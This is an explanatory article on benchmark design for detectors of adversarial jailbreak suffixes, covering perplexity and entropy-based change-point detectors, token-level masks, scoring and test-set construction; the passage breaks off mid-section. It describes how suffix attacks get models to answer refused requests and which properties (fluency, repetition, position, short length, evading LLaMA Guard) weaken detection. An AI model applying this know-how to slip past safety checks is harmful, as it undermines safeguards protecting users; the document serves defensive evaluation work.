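# Benchmark design for detecting adversarial suffix attacks on language models, by prompt and by token

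## What is an adversarial suffix, and what does a detector report?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request to make a language model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The best-known version dates from July 2023, and researchers published the first detectors within weeks. A detector classifies a prompt by whether it contains such a string. Some detectors give only this verdict, while others also mark the words that form the suffix, so that a system can remove them or an analyst can see what triggered the detection. A benchmark for these detectors consists of labeled prompts, some attacked and some ordinary, and rules for scoring. It needs to score verdict and location separately, because a detector can get one right and the other badly wrong.

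Few evaluations measure detection both by prompt and by token. The earliest of the three most relevant here is *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Forough, Maheri and Haddadi (2025) trained two neural networks in *GuardNet*, one for prompts and one for tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for the point in a prompt where the suffix begins, in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*.

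### Tokens, refusals and the appended string

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a chat service, the user's message is the only part of the model's input that the user controls. The operator places a system prompt before it, with standing instructions for how the model should behave, and the service adds markers that show where the message starts and ends.

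Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), defines a jailbreak as an input that gets a model past this training. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for example as role-play stories. A suffix attack instead leaves the request unchanged and adds tokens after it. In an example on a conference poster by Hu and colleagues, a model declines a request for a plan to steal from a charity but begins to outline the plan when a suffix is added.

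A schematic prompt will serve for all the arithmetic below. Its request is "Please write a short note that thanks my neighbour for the soup", which stands in for something a model would refuse. Count each of its 12 words as one token. After it come 20 suffix tokens, written here only as placeholders:

> Please write a short note that thanks my neighbour for the soup ⟨s1⟩ ⟨s2⟩ … ⟨s20⟩

The prompt has 32 tokens, and the suffix is the last 20, so its onset (the position of its first token) is token 13. Twenty tokens is a realistic length, which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also used when they tested simple defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

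*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack they were defending against, which is named after its search procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% against the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of that year. The suffixes were plainly gibberish, made up of stray punctuation, scraps of code and words run together, so anyone who looked at such a prompt could see where the request ended.

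With the search methods of 2023, suffixes could not be made both readable and effective. When Jain and colleagues made the search favour ordinary-looking text as well, the suffixes lost their effect as the weight on readability grew. Later families, among them AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, produce suffixes that read like ordinary text and still work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a filter for improbable text on a related problem, instructions that an attacker plants in an email which the model later retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable ones.

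### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

"Improbable" has an exact meaning here. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The surprisal of the token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 under the model has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. Hu and colleagues call the same quantity the perplexity of a token. The first token of a text has a high surprisal whatever it is, because nothing comes before it, and their detector kept flagging it until they cancelled its contribution.

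Perplexity proper belongs to a stretch of text. It is the exponential of the mean surprisal over its $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on (geometric) average, as improbable as one draw from 20 equally likely options.

Next-token entropy is the measure that readers most easily confuse with surprisal. It describes the whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ before the next token is known:

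$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. A token's actual surprisal can be very different. Suppose the model gives 0.99 to one continuation and 0.01 to another. The entropy is about 0.06, but if the unlikely token appears, its surprisal is 4.6. Gibberish has high surprisal because it contains such improbable tokens. A fluent suffix may contain none and still lead to contexts where many continuations are about equally plausible, so entropy stays high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that an attack might move toward such contexts because they give the attacker more tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent.

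### How three detectors work

The simplest detector computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and computed their perplexity using GPT-2, a small and by then old open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and none fell below 200 after they excluded prompts that still contained the search's starting string of exclamation marks. But some benign prompts had perplexities ten times those of the attacks, especially single words, short phrases, and prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. Attacks are fairly long because they contain a full request and a suffix, whereas many of the high-perplexity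 benign prompts were very short. The classifier separated GCG prompts from ordinary ones well, but it missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test set because their perplexity was similar to that of normal prose.

Another drawback of averaging over the whole prompt is that harmless text can dilute the suffix's effect on perplexity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the 12 request tokens of the schematic prompt have a mean surprisal of 3 and the 20 suffix tokens have a mean of 8. The mean over all 32 tokens is 6.1 and the perplexity is about 457, compared with 20 for the request alone. Adding 200 tokens of harmless text with a mean surprisal of 3 in front lowers the prompt's perplexity to about 31, even though the suffix is unchanged.

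Windowed perplexity guards against this dilution. Jain and colleagues split the prompt into contiguous 10-token chunks, compute each chunk's mean surprisal, and flag the prompt if any chunk exceeds a threshold. In the example, tokens 21 to 30 all belong to the suffix, so the highest chunk scores 8 with or without the 200 extra tokens. They set the threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so none of those requests triggers the filter. The filter caught every GCG attack on the five models they tested, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, compared with about 6% for whole-prompt perplexity. Jain and colleagues judged that rejecting one benign request in ten would be untenable.

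A window also gives the suffix's rough location. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use windowed perplexity as a baseline, with chunks of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, and place the alarm at the first token of the first chunk above the threshold. The suffix may start partway through a chunk. In the schematic prompt, the chunk from token 11 to token 20 holds two request tokens and eight suffix tokens, and its mean is 7. With a threshold of 6, the alarm falls on token 11, two tokens before the suffix starts.

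Their own detector has no fixed window, and it reads entropy in place of surprisal. It belongs to the family of change-point methods, which statisticians developed to notice when a stream of measurements has shifted to a new level. The calculation starts with the system prompt. An operator's system prompt stays the same from one request to the next, so the entropies $H_1, \dots, H_m$ along its tokens show what is normal for that model in that deployment. The detector takes their median $\hat\mu$ as the normal level. For the normal spread $\hat\sigma$ it takes the median distance from that median and multiplies it by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Medians have the advantage that a few extreme tokens in the system prompt hardly move them. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised entropy:

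$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

The detector adds these values up as it goes along the message, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm at the first position where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. At every step it subtracts a constant $k$, called the slack, so that small positive fluctuations do not add up; the main experiments set $k$ to zero. While the entropy moves around its normal level, positive and negative values of $Z_t$ roughly cancel and $W_t$ keeps returning to zero. One uncertain token raises $W_t$ briefly, while a lasting rise in entropy, even a slight one, keeps pushing it up.

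Besides the alarm, the detector reports a score for the prompt and an estimate of where the suffix begins. The score is the highest value that $W_t$ reaches anywhere in the message, so one can rank prompts without fixing $h$. The onset estimate is the position just after $W_t$ was last zero before the alarm. Suppose that in the schematic prompt the suffix begins at token 13, $W_t$ is zero at that token, $Z_t$ equals 1 from token 14 onward, and $h$ is 8. The sum reaches 8 at token 21, which triggers the alarm, and the onset estimate is token 14. The estimate is one token late because the entropy $H_{13}$ is by definition computed only from the tokens before position 13, so the first suffix token cannot affect the measurement until position 14. The alarm comes seven tokens after the estimated onset because the sum takes that long to reach $h$.

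A short suffix may end before the detector's running sum reaches the threshold. The example traces on the Alshaalan and Rodrigues poster use a threshold of 43.9 with zero slack. For a sum that starts from zero at the onset to reach that threshold within a 20-token suffix, $Z_t$ must average about 2.3 over the 19 positions that the suffix can influence, whereas a 100-token suffix needs an average of less than 0.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues make modest claims for the theory. The classical method has proven guarantees on how quickly it responds, but these assume independent observations and a proper likelihood ratio. Successive tokens depend heavily on each other, and entropy is only a heuristic substitute for that ratio. The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not give to outside users.

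### A label for the prompt and a mask over its tokens

A detector's output takes one of two forms, whatever its method. Sequence-level detection gives the whole prompt a single label, which is 1 if the detector decides that the prompt contains an adversarial suffix and 0 if not. Token-level detection gives a mask, which labels each token 1 if the detector assigns it to the suffix and 0 if not. The correct mask for the schematic prompt is 12 zeros followed by 20 ones.

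Detectors relate the prompt label to the token mask in different ways. Hu and colleagues, whose method splits a prompt into runs of ordinary and suspicious tokens, compute the mask first and label the prompt an attack if at least one token is marked 1, so a single wrongly flagged token turns a benign prompt into a false alarm. GuardNet starts with the label. One network judges the prompt, and a second produces the mask only if the first finds an attack. The system then deletes the marked tokens and forwards the rest to the model. If the first network misses an attack, the second never runs. The change-point detector produces a label and an onset, which can be turned into a mask by marking every token from the onset to the end of the message. This mask is accurate only if the attacker puts nothing after the suffix.

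### The measures

All the usual scores rest on four counts. At the sequence level, a true positive is an attack that the detector flags, a false positive is a benign prompt that it flags, a false negative is an attack that it misses, and a true negative is a benign prompt that it leaves alone. At the token level the same four counts apply to single tokens, with "belongs to the suffix" in place of "is an attack". Abbreviating them as TP, FP, FN and TN:

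$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved it, and recall is the share of true items that the detector found. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts, or of tokens outside the suffix, that the detector flags. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

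$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

For masks there is also intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the number of tokens that are both flagged and truly in the suffix by the number that are either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 and IoU don't count true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for leaving ordinary text unflagged, but flagging it lowers both scores.

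These measures all require a fixed threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is computed from the detector's raw score, such as the highest $W_t$ or the highest chunk mean, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 9 and 4 and three benign prompts score 1, 3 and 6, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score gives 0.5. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks prompts, so the number of benign prompts flagged at an operator's threshold has to be measured separately.

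### Three detectors on the same prompt

Three detectors could all flag the 32-token schematic prompt as an attack yet mark different tokens. The first marks a single token inside the suffix. The second marks all 32 tokens, including the request. The third marks the last 18 tokens, starting at token 15, two tokens after the suffix begins.

| Tokens marked | Prompt flagged? | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | IoU | Token false positive rate |
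|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix token | Yes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All 32 tokens | Yes | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Tokens 15 to 32 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

All three detectors score a hit at the sequence level, but their IoU ranges from 0.05 to 0.90. The single-token detector has perfect token precision because the one token it marked belongs to the suffix, so only its low recall shows that it missed the rest. The detector that marks every token gets an F1 of 0.77 without any skill. Its IoU of 0.625 is the suffix's share of the prompt, 20 tokens out of 32, and would rise if the suffix were longer or the request shorter. Its false positive rate of 1.00 shows the problem, as would any benign prompt, which it would also flag.

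F1 is higher than IoU in every row. For any one mask, F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two metrics always rank masks for the same prompt in the same order, and F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1. A reader who compares an F1 from one paper with an IoU from another can mistake this difference for a difference in detector performance.

How much the location matters depends on what the system does next. If it refuses every flagged prompt, all three detectors work equally well on this prompt. If it deletes the marked tokens and passes on the rest, as GuardNet does, the single-token detector leaves 19 of the 20 suffix tokens in place, and the detector that marks everything causes the user's request to be deleted along with the attack. With the late detector, the system passes on the request followed by two stray tokens.

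## Which attacks should the test set contain, and how are their tokens labelled?

Comparing masks, as in the table above, requires knowing where the suffix begins. A real test set holds hundreds of attacks, and its builder chooses which search methods they come from and how to determine each boundary. These choices differed so much across the three main evaluations that their scores measure performance on three different detection problems.

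### The attacks in the three evaluations

Hu and colleagues generated 107 suffixes with GCG and appended them to requests taken from Zou and colleagues. The suffixes they print are all gibberish, so their results provide no evidence about fluent ones.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues appended suffixes from five families to harmful requests, 1,012 in all:

| Family | Attacks | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
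| GCG | 200 | Swaps tokens in a string of fixed length, using the model's gradients to pick promising swaps |
| AutoDAN | 200 | Writes the suffix from left to right, choosing tokens that are both effective and readable |
| AdvPrompter | 312 | Trains a small language model to write suffixes |
| BEAST | 100 | Extends several candidate strings at once and keeps the best (beam search) |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | Recombines the best candidate prompts of each round (a genetic algorithm) |

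AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA are separate methods by different authors, despite the name. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use AutoDAN-HGA's optimised text as a "suffix-style payload".

For some of the GCG suffixes, the search also tried to evade LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe prompts. These suffixes are harder for LLaMA Guard to detect, but they are not a targeted test of the change-point detector because the search did not try to lower entropy. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) more severely tested their own method, which finds instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. They designed eight of their sixteen attacks to evade individual steps of the method. A fixed set of suffixes cannot target detectors that do not exist yet, so a benchmark should include the search code as well as the suffixes.

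Forough and colleagues took their attacks from two methods, PLeak and LLM-Fuzzer, both run against LLaMA-2-7B. PLeak searches for a query that makes an application reveal its hidden system prompt, rather than one that gets an answer the model would otherwise refuse. LLM-Fuzzer combines 77 hand-written jailbreak templates, such as role-play stories, with 100 unsafe questions. It inserts, deletes and replaces tokens anywhere in the template, and many of the resulting prompts have no suffix. Forough and colleagues do not report the number of attack prompts.

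*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes token-level attacks, which optimise one part of the input, from prompt-level attacks, which change the whole prompt. These names describe what the attacker alters, not the level at which a detector reports. A benchmark for suffix detectors should put prompt-level attacks in a separate group.

### How the mix changes a pooled score

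If a benchmark compares every attack family with the same benign prompts, the pooled AUROC is an average of the families' AUROCs, weighted by each family's share $w_f$ of the attacks:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_f w_f \,\text{AUROC}_f$$

Recall at a fixed threshold averages in the same way. In an example with invented scores, detector A has an AUROC of 0.99 on GCG and 0.60 on every other family, while detector B has 0.80 on GCG and 0.75 on the others. On a set that contains only GCG, A scores higher, by 0.99 to 0.80. On the five-family mix above, where GCG makes up a fifth of the attacks, B scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.68. A scores higher than B only when GCG's share passes 44%.

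Something like this may have happened in practice. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also report results for an earlier pool of 724 attacks from three families (GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter). With LLaMA-2-7B, their detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on that pool, compared with 0.81 for windowed perplexity (15-token chunks). On the five-family pool the figures are 0.88 and 0.77, so the detector's lead grew from 0.03 to 0.11. The benign prompts also changed, so the attacks may account for only part of that increase.

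Their main results pool all five families, but in their appendix the detector's running sum tends to climb quickly on GCG suffixes and more gradually, with wide variation, on AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. Forough and colleagues report each of their datasets separately, which reveals differences that an average would hide. Their token-level F1 is 90.0% on PLeak prompts built from financial news, 91.2% on PLeak prompts built from film reviews, and 74.7% on LLM-Fuzzer. Yet LLM-Fuzzer has the highest prompt-level F1 of the three, at 99.8%.

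Reporting results separately for each attack family requires enough attacks in each. If a detector catches 80% of 100 independent attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 200 attacks it is about 5.5. The 100 BEAST prompts are therefore enough to show a large drop in detection, but not to tell which of two good detectors is better.

### Length, position, target model and repetition

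A suffix's length can favour one detector over another. Windowed perplexity with 10-token chunks works best when at least one chunk lies wholly inside the suffix. Because the suffix can start anywhere relative to the chunks, only a suffix of 19 tokens or more is certain to contain a whole chunk. A 10-token suffix does so in only one of ten possible alignments. The 20-token suffix that Jain and colleagues used is barely long enough for 10-token chunks, and 20-token chunks would need a suffix of at least 39 tokens. Benchmark builders can set the length of a GCG suffix directly and should include several lengths. Alshaalan and Rodrigues record each suffix's length but do not break their scores down by it.

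Attackers can also add length by repetition. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) point out that earlier researchers had defeated perplexity filters just by repeating the prompt or the suffix. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the mean surprisal. A few repeated suffixes would be easy to add to any test set.

Position matters because attackers can choose it. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) finds that success rates change when the search optimises tokens at the start of the prompt, or when an attacker moves a finished suffix elsewhere. It concludes that evaluations with one fixed position overestimate a model's robustness. That finding is about attacks, not detectors, but moving existing strings to the front is an easy way to test detectors too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave prefixes to future work. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*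 (2025) varies the position of planted instructions in its detection training data. The instruction is at the head of the document in 15% of samples, in the middle in 30% and at the tail in 15%, and the other 40% are clean.

A suffix's target model is the one it was optimized to break. A suffix that AutoDAN made readable for one model has high probability under that model, but may have lower probability under another. This affects any detector that uses surprisal or entropy from the model it protects. Alshaalan and Rodrigues run the same user messages through six models but do not state which model each suffix targeted. A benchmark should record each suffix's target model and report results on that model separately from results on other models.

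A test set that repeats base requests has fewer independent examples than its size suggests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released, has 520 requests. If Alshaalan and Rodrigues drew on it, their 1,012 attacks use each request about twice on average, or more often if they used only some of the 520. For a detector with a single tuned threshold, this repetition mainly widens the margin of error, but a trained network can learn the repeated text itself. The LLM-Fuzzer prompts come from only 77 templates, so a random split will put variants of the same template in both the training and the test data. Forough and colleagues describe a five-fold split but no grouping by template, so part of the 99.8% may come from recognising templates.

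Khachaturov and Mullins handled repetition better. They collected 419,429 unique suffixes and took harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000. They divided both collections into training, validation and test parts before joining suffixes to instructions. Each instruction occurs about eight times on average, but always within the same part.

Removing duplicates is a necessary first step. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a public contest in planting instructions in emails, has 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 unique prompts, because contestants tried the same prompt at several levels. Exact matching misses reworded copies. *SoK* (2026) compiles 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets into PICorpus, which separates reusable templates from their payloads where the text allows. A benchmark builder could use this separation to keep all uses of one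 template in the same part of the data.

### Does a suffix have to work?

A search can run out of steps and still return a string, so a pool of suffixes may contain some that never made any model comply. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report checking whether their suffixes worked on any of their six models. This matters most for AutoDAN-HGA, whose text they adapted to a suffix format, and for suffixes they transferred from one model to another. Hu and colleagues do not describe a check either. Forough and colleagues describe LLM-Fuzzer as submitting each candidate to the target model and discarding failures, so those prompts presumably worked on LLaMA-2-7B.

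Failed suffixes are worth keeping in the test set because an operator wants to know about attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Filtering by success would also give each model a different set of prompts, so scores for two models would no longer be based on the same test. But results on an unfiltered set cannot show that a detector catches the attacks that do harm.

Failed suffixes may be hard to detect. The GCG prompts with the lowest perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas still contained the exclamation marks that the search started from. If those prompts came from searches that had made little progress, then failed attacks were the hardest for a perplexity filter to detect.

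It is best to keep every suffix and record whether each one worked on each model. Success rates in attack papers can hide how many suffixes fail, because some papers, including Khachaturov and Mullins, count an attack as successful if at least one of $k$ suffixes gets an answer. Suppose each suffix works 10% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 tries per request, the attack succeeds on $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ of requests, but about 90% of the suffixes in a benchmark built from all of them would be failures.

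An attack also counts as successful only if the model would have refused the request without the suffix. A suffix attached to a harmless Alpaca instruction, as in the training data of Khachaturov and Mullins, cannot meet this condition because the model would not refuse the instruction anyway. Such prompts can still test whether a detector reacts to the suffix or to the harmful topic.

### Recording the boundary or aligning two prompts

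The simplest way to label tokens is to record where the suffix begins when joining it to the request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues store the suffix's start and length, counted in tokens from the beginning of the user's message, so a longer system prompt does not change these values. Hu and colleagues do not describe their labelling rule.

Recorded labels mark where a token came from, not whether it looks suspicious. The suffixes that Hu and colleagues print contain ordinary words such as "please", "write" and "exactly" among the gibberish. These all count as suffix tokens, so a detector that misses them loses recall. This rule is right for a system that deletes what it flags, because the search chose the ordinary words too and they may contribute to the attack. Fluent suffixes have to be labelled this way, since nearly every word in them looks ordinary.

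Forough and colleagues instead reconstruct the labels after the attack. They align each attacked prompt with its original, label unchanged tokens 0 and label every other token 1. This works without a record of how the attack was made and can handle changes scattered through a prompt. For a plain suffix, it usually gives the same labels as such a record would.

Alignment can mislabel tokens when the suffix repeats words from the request. Suppose the request ends in "for the soup" and the suffix is "⟨s1⟩ the soup". An alignment may match the request's last two words to their first occurrence, which correctly marks "⟨s1⟩ the soup" as new. Or it may match them to their second occurrence, which wrongly marks "the soup ⟨s1⟩" as new. Both alignments have three inserted tokens, so counting edits cannot distinguish them. Forough and colleagues do not name their alignment algorithm or say how it breaks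 ties.

Templates cause a larger problem, because the mask depends on what counts as the original. If the original is the bare unsafe question, every token of the role-play story around it gets a 1. If the original is the hand-written template, only the tokens that LLM-Fuzzer changed get a 1, and most of the jailbreak counts as benign. Forough and colleagues refer only to a "benign prompt" and its adversarial counterpart, so it is unclear which original applies to LLM-Fuzzer.

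A token mask is not useful when an attack rewrites the whole prompt. Jia and colleagues make the same point about documents: if the attacker controls all the text, there is nothing to locate. A benchmark can still count such prompts in its sequence-level scores but should leave them out of its token-level scores, and it should report how many prompts each score covers. In the earlier pool of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, for instance, 714 of the 724 attacks have span labels.

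### Storing character offsets

A suffix boundary given as a token position holds for only one tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's six models include LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which use different tokenisers. A single token can also span the end of the request and the start of the suffix. Leading spaces can matter too. *Snare* (2026), a defence that checks for particular suffixes, matches token IDs for Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 because string matching cannot reliably tell a token with a leading space from one without. For Vicuna it matches strings.

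Character offsets avoid most of these difficulties. The builder stores the exact text of the user's message and the positions of the suffix's first and last characters. Each tokeniser then maps its tokens to the characters they cover, and a token gets the label 1 if it covers any character of the suffix.

The schematic request, "Please write a short note that thanks my neighbour for the soup", has 63 characters, numbered 0 to 62. Add the invented, harmless suffix "s ]] kettle" with no space in front, so that it occupies characters 63 to 73. Two made-up tokenisers, which agree on the first 11 words, might cut the rest as follows, with ␣ standing for a space:

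| Tokeniser | Tokens after "the", with the characters they cover | Onset | Tokens labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ␣soups (58–63), ␣]] (64–66), ␣kettle (67–73) | Token 12 | 3 |
| B | ␣soup (58–62), s (63), ␣] (64–65), ] (66), ␣ket (67–70), tle (71–73) | Token 13 | 5 |

One pair of character positions gives a correct mask for both. If the builder had stored B's token numbers, 13 to 17, and applied them to A, the mask would have missed the merged token and run three tokens past the end of the prompt.

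Tokeniser A's "␣soups" covers five characters of the request and one of the suffix. The rule above labels it 1, while a majority rule would label it 0. Both rules are defensible, as is leaving such tokens out of the score, but the benchmark has to state which it uses because the choice affects the best score a detector can reach. Khachaturov and Mullins put a single space between request and suffix, which prevents most merging. Some test prompts should have no space, since an attacker may leave it out.

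The stored text must be the string that the model received. GCG searches over token IDs, and decoding the tokens it finds into text and then tokenising that text again may produce different tokens.

### Labelled spans in recent datasets

Most datasets from 2025 and 2026 that label spans deal with planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, had GPT-4 put tags around instructions, and when they checked 100 samples per run by hand they found under 5% mislabelled. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), the mask shows the model which part of its input is untrusted. The labelling rules vary widely:

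| Source | Size | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Khachaturov and Mullins | 419,429 suffixes | Every sentence-like segment that contains any part of the suffix |
| Jia and colleagues | Eleven datasets, sixteen attacks | The planted instruction and its data, with any separator before it and any optimised suffix after it |
| *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* | 18,891 and 19,000 documents from two sources | The planted instruction, at a known position |
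| Das and colleagues | 4,000 samples, plus 5,431 synthetic ones for a second version | Any instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not |
| *Semantic Overlays* | Includes 1,920 copying tasks and 4,800 access-code tasks | The whole passage, whether or not it contains an attack |
| *LLMail-Inject* | 208,095 unique prompts | The whole prompt, with no span |

The same detector can score perfectly under one labelling rule and near zero under another. If a 300-word email contains a 20-word planted instruction and a detector marks exactly those 20 words, its IoU is 1 under the rule of Jia and colleagues but 0.07 against a mask over the whole email. The detector would also have to mark a harmless note asking the recipient's AI assistant to file the message under the rule used by Das and colleagues.

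Only Khachaturov and Mullins's collection consists of jailbreak suffixes, and these all come from GCG or from models trained to imitate it. To get labelled fluent suffixes, a benchmark builder has to run the searches and record where each suffix joins the prompt, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did.

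## Which benign prompts should the test set contain?

Benign prompts have no adversarial suffix, but their requests can be harmful or harmless. The three main evaluations differ in which kinds of request they include, and this determines what a detector must identify to score well.

Hu and colleagues' 107 benign prompts are harmful requests with no suffix, such as a request for instructions for stealing someone's identity. Their attacks are the same kind of request followed by a GCG suffix, so the two classes differ in little besides the suffix.

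Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared harmful requests that have suffixes with harmless requests that don't. For each model, they drew 506 harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and 506 from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions built with the help of large language models. The two classes therefore differ in topic, source and language as well as in whether they have a suffix.

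Forough and colleagues ran the attack on benign text, which for the PLeak datasets was sentences from financial news or film reviews. For LLM-Fuzzer they name only jailbreak templates and unsafe questions, so it is unclear what the benign prompts are. The benign half must be about as large as the attack half, because a baseline that flagged nearly everything had a precision of 50.1%. If the benign prompts are bare unsafe questions, the prompt-level F1 of 99.8% measures how well GuardNet distinguishes one-line questions from long role-play stories. If they are ordinary requests, the network may have learned to recognise unsafe topics.

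### Separating the suffix from the topic

A classifier that recognises harmful topics can do well in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test design without detecting any suffixes. They ran one such classifier, LLaMA Guard, on a separate stream of 724 attacks and 16,573 harmless prompts. Its first version caught 85% of the attacks with a precision of 0.77, which implies a false positive rate of about 1%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues present it as a safety classifier, but a reader who saw only these figures could mistake it for a good suffix detector.

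A benchmark needs harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a suffix, to tell the two abilities apart. The table uses invented rates to show how often two detectors flag prompts in each of these four groups.

| Request | Suffix? | Topic detector flags | Suffix detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful | No | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | Yes | 5% | 90% |
| Harmless | No | 5% | 5% |

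Alshaalan and Rodrigues compare the top row with the bottom row, and the topic detector looks better because it catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. Hu and colleagues hold the harmful topic constant by comparing the top two rows. In that comparison, the topic detector flags attacks and benign prompts equally often, so it does no better than chance. Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the suffix for harmless requests, as in the training data of Khachaturov and Mullins.

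The remaining comparisons test directly whether a detector responds to topic. One compares harmful and harmless requests that both lack a suffix, and a suffix detector should score the two groups the same. The other compares harmless requests with a suffix to harmful requests without one. The topic detector ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.05, while the suffix detector's AUROC is 0.93.

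A benchmark should report separate false positive rates for harmless requests and for harmful requests that have no suffix. Blocking a harmless request leaves a user without an answer, whereas blocking a harmful one matters little because the model would probably have refused it anyway. A pooled rate would depend on how many of each the builder happened to include.

In the cell that pairs harmless requests with suffixes, a GCG suffix is easy to reuse because it is gibberish. A fluent suffix may refer to the request it was written for, so after a harmless request it could read as a sudden change of subject. That would raise surprisal where the two texts meet and make the suffix easier to find than in a real attack. Choosing harmless requests on similar subjects should reduce the problem. JailbreakBench supplies paired harmful and benign requests that would suit this purpose. *Making Your LLMs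 More Objective* (2026) uses JailbreakBench to check that safety training leaves legitimate requests unaffected.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used the same 850 distinct harmful requests in both harmful cells. They tested each request with an attack called SAA, which combines a template with an optimised suffix, and again with the suffix removed. One of their detectors was MTK, from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which compares a prompt's internal representations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.

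At a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' prompts, MTK on Llama-2 flagged 11% of the harmful requests with the suffix and 94% without it. On Llama-3 the figures were 1% and 97%. On Mistral it flagged nearly all prompts of both kinds, and on Vicuna very few of either. MTK is designed to detect harmful intent, so it is correct to flag a harmful request that has no suffix. As a suffix detector on the two Llama models, however, it would do worse than chance at separating these requests. Tehabsim and colleagues do not state whether they kept the attack's template when they removed the suffix, so the template may account for part of the difference.

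The change-point detector has passed a partial test of the same kind. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that on LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, the detector never raised an alarm before the suffix began. It reads from left to right, so the same harmful requests without a suffix would not have triggered it either, although they may have been too short for its running sum to reach the threshold. Windowed perplexity with one-token chunks raised an alarm inside the request in about 24% of the attacks it flagged.

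### How perplexity matching works

Overall perplexity, like topic, can be an unwanted cue. If the benign prompts are simple English questions, many attacks will have a higher perplexity than any of them, and even a crude filter will score well. Alshaalan and Rodrigues removed this cue by choosing benign prompts whose perplexities are distributed like those of the attacks.

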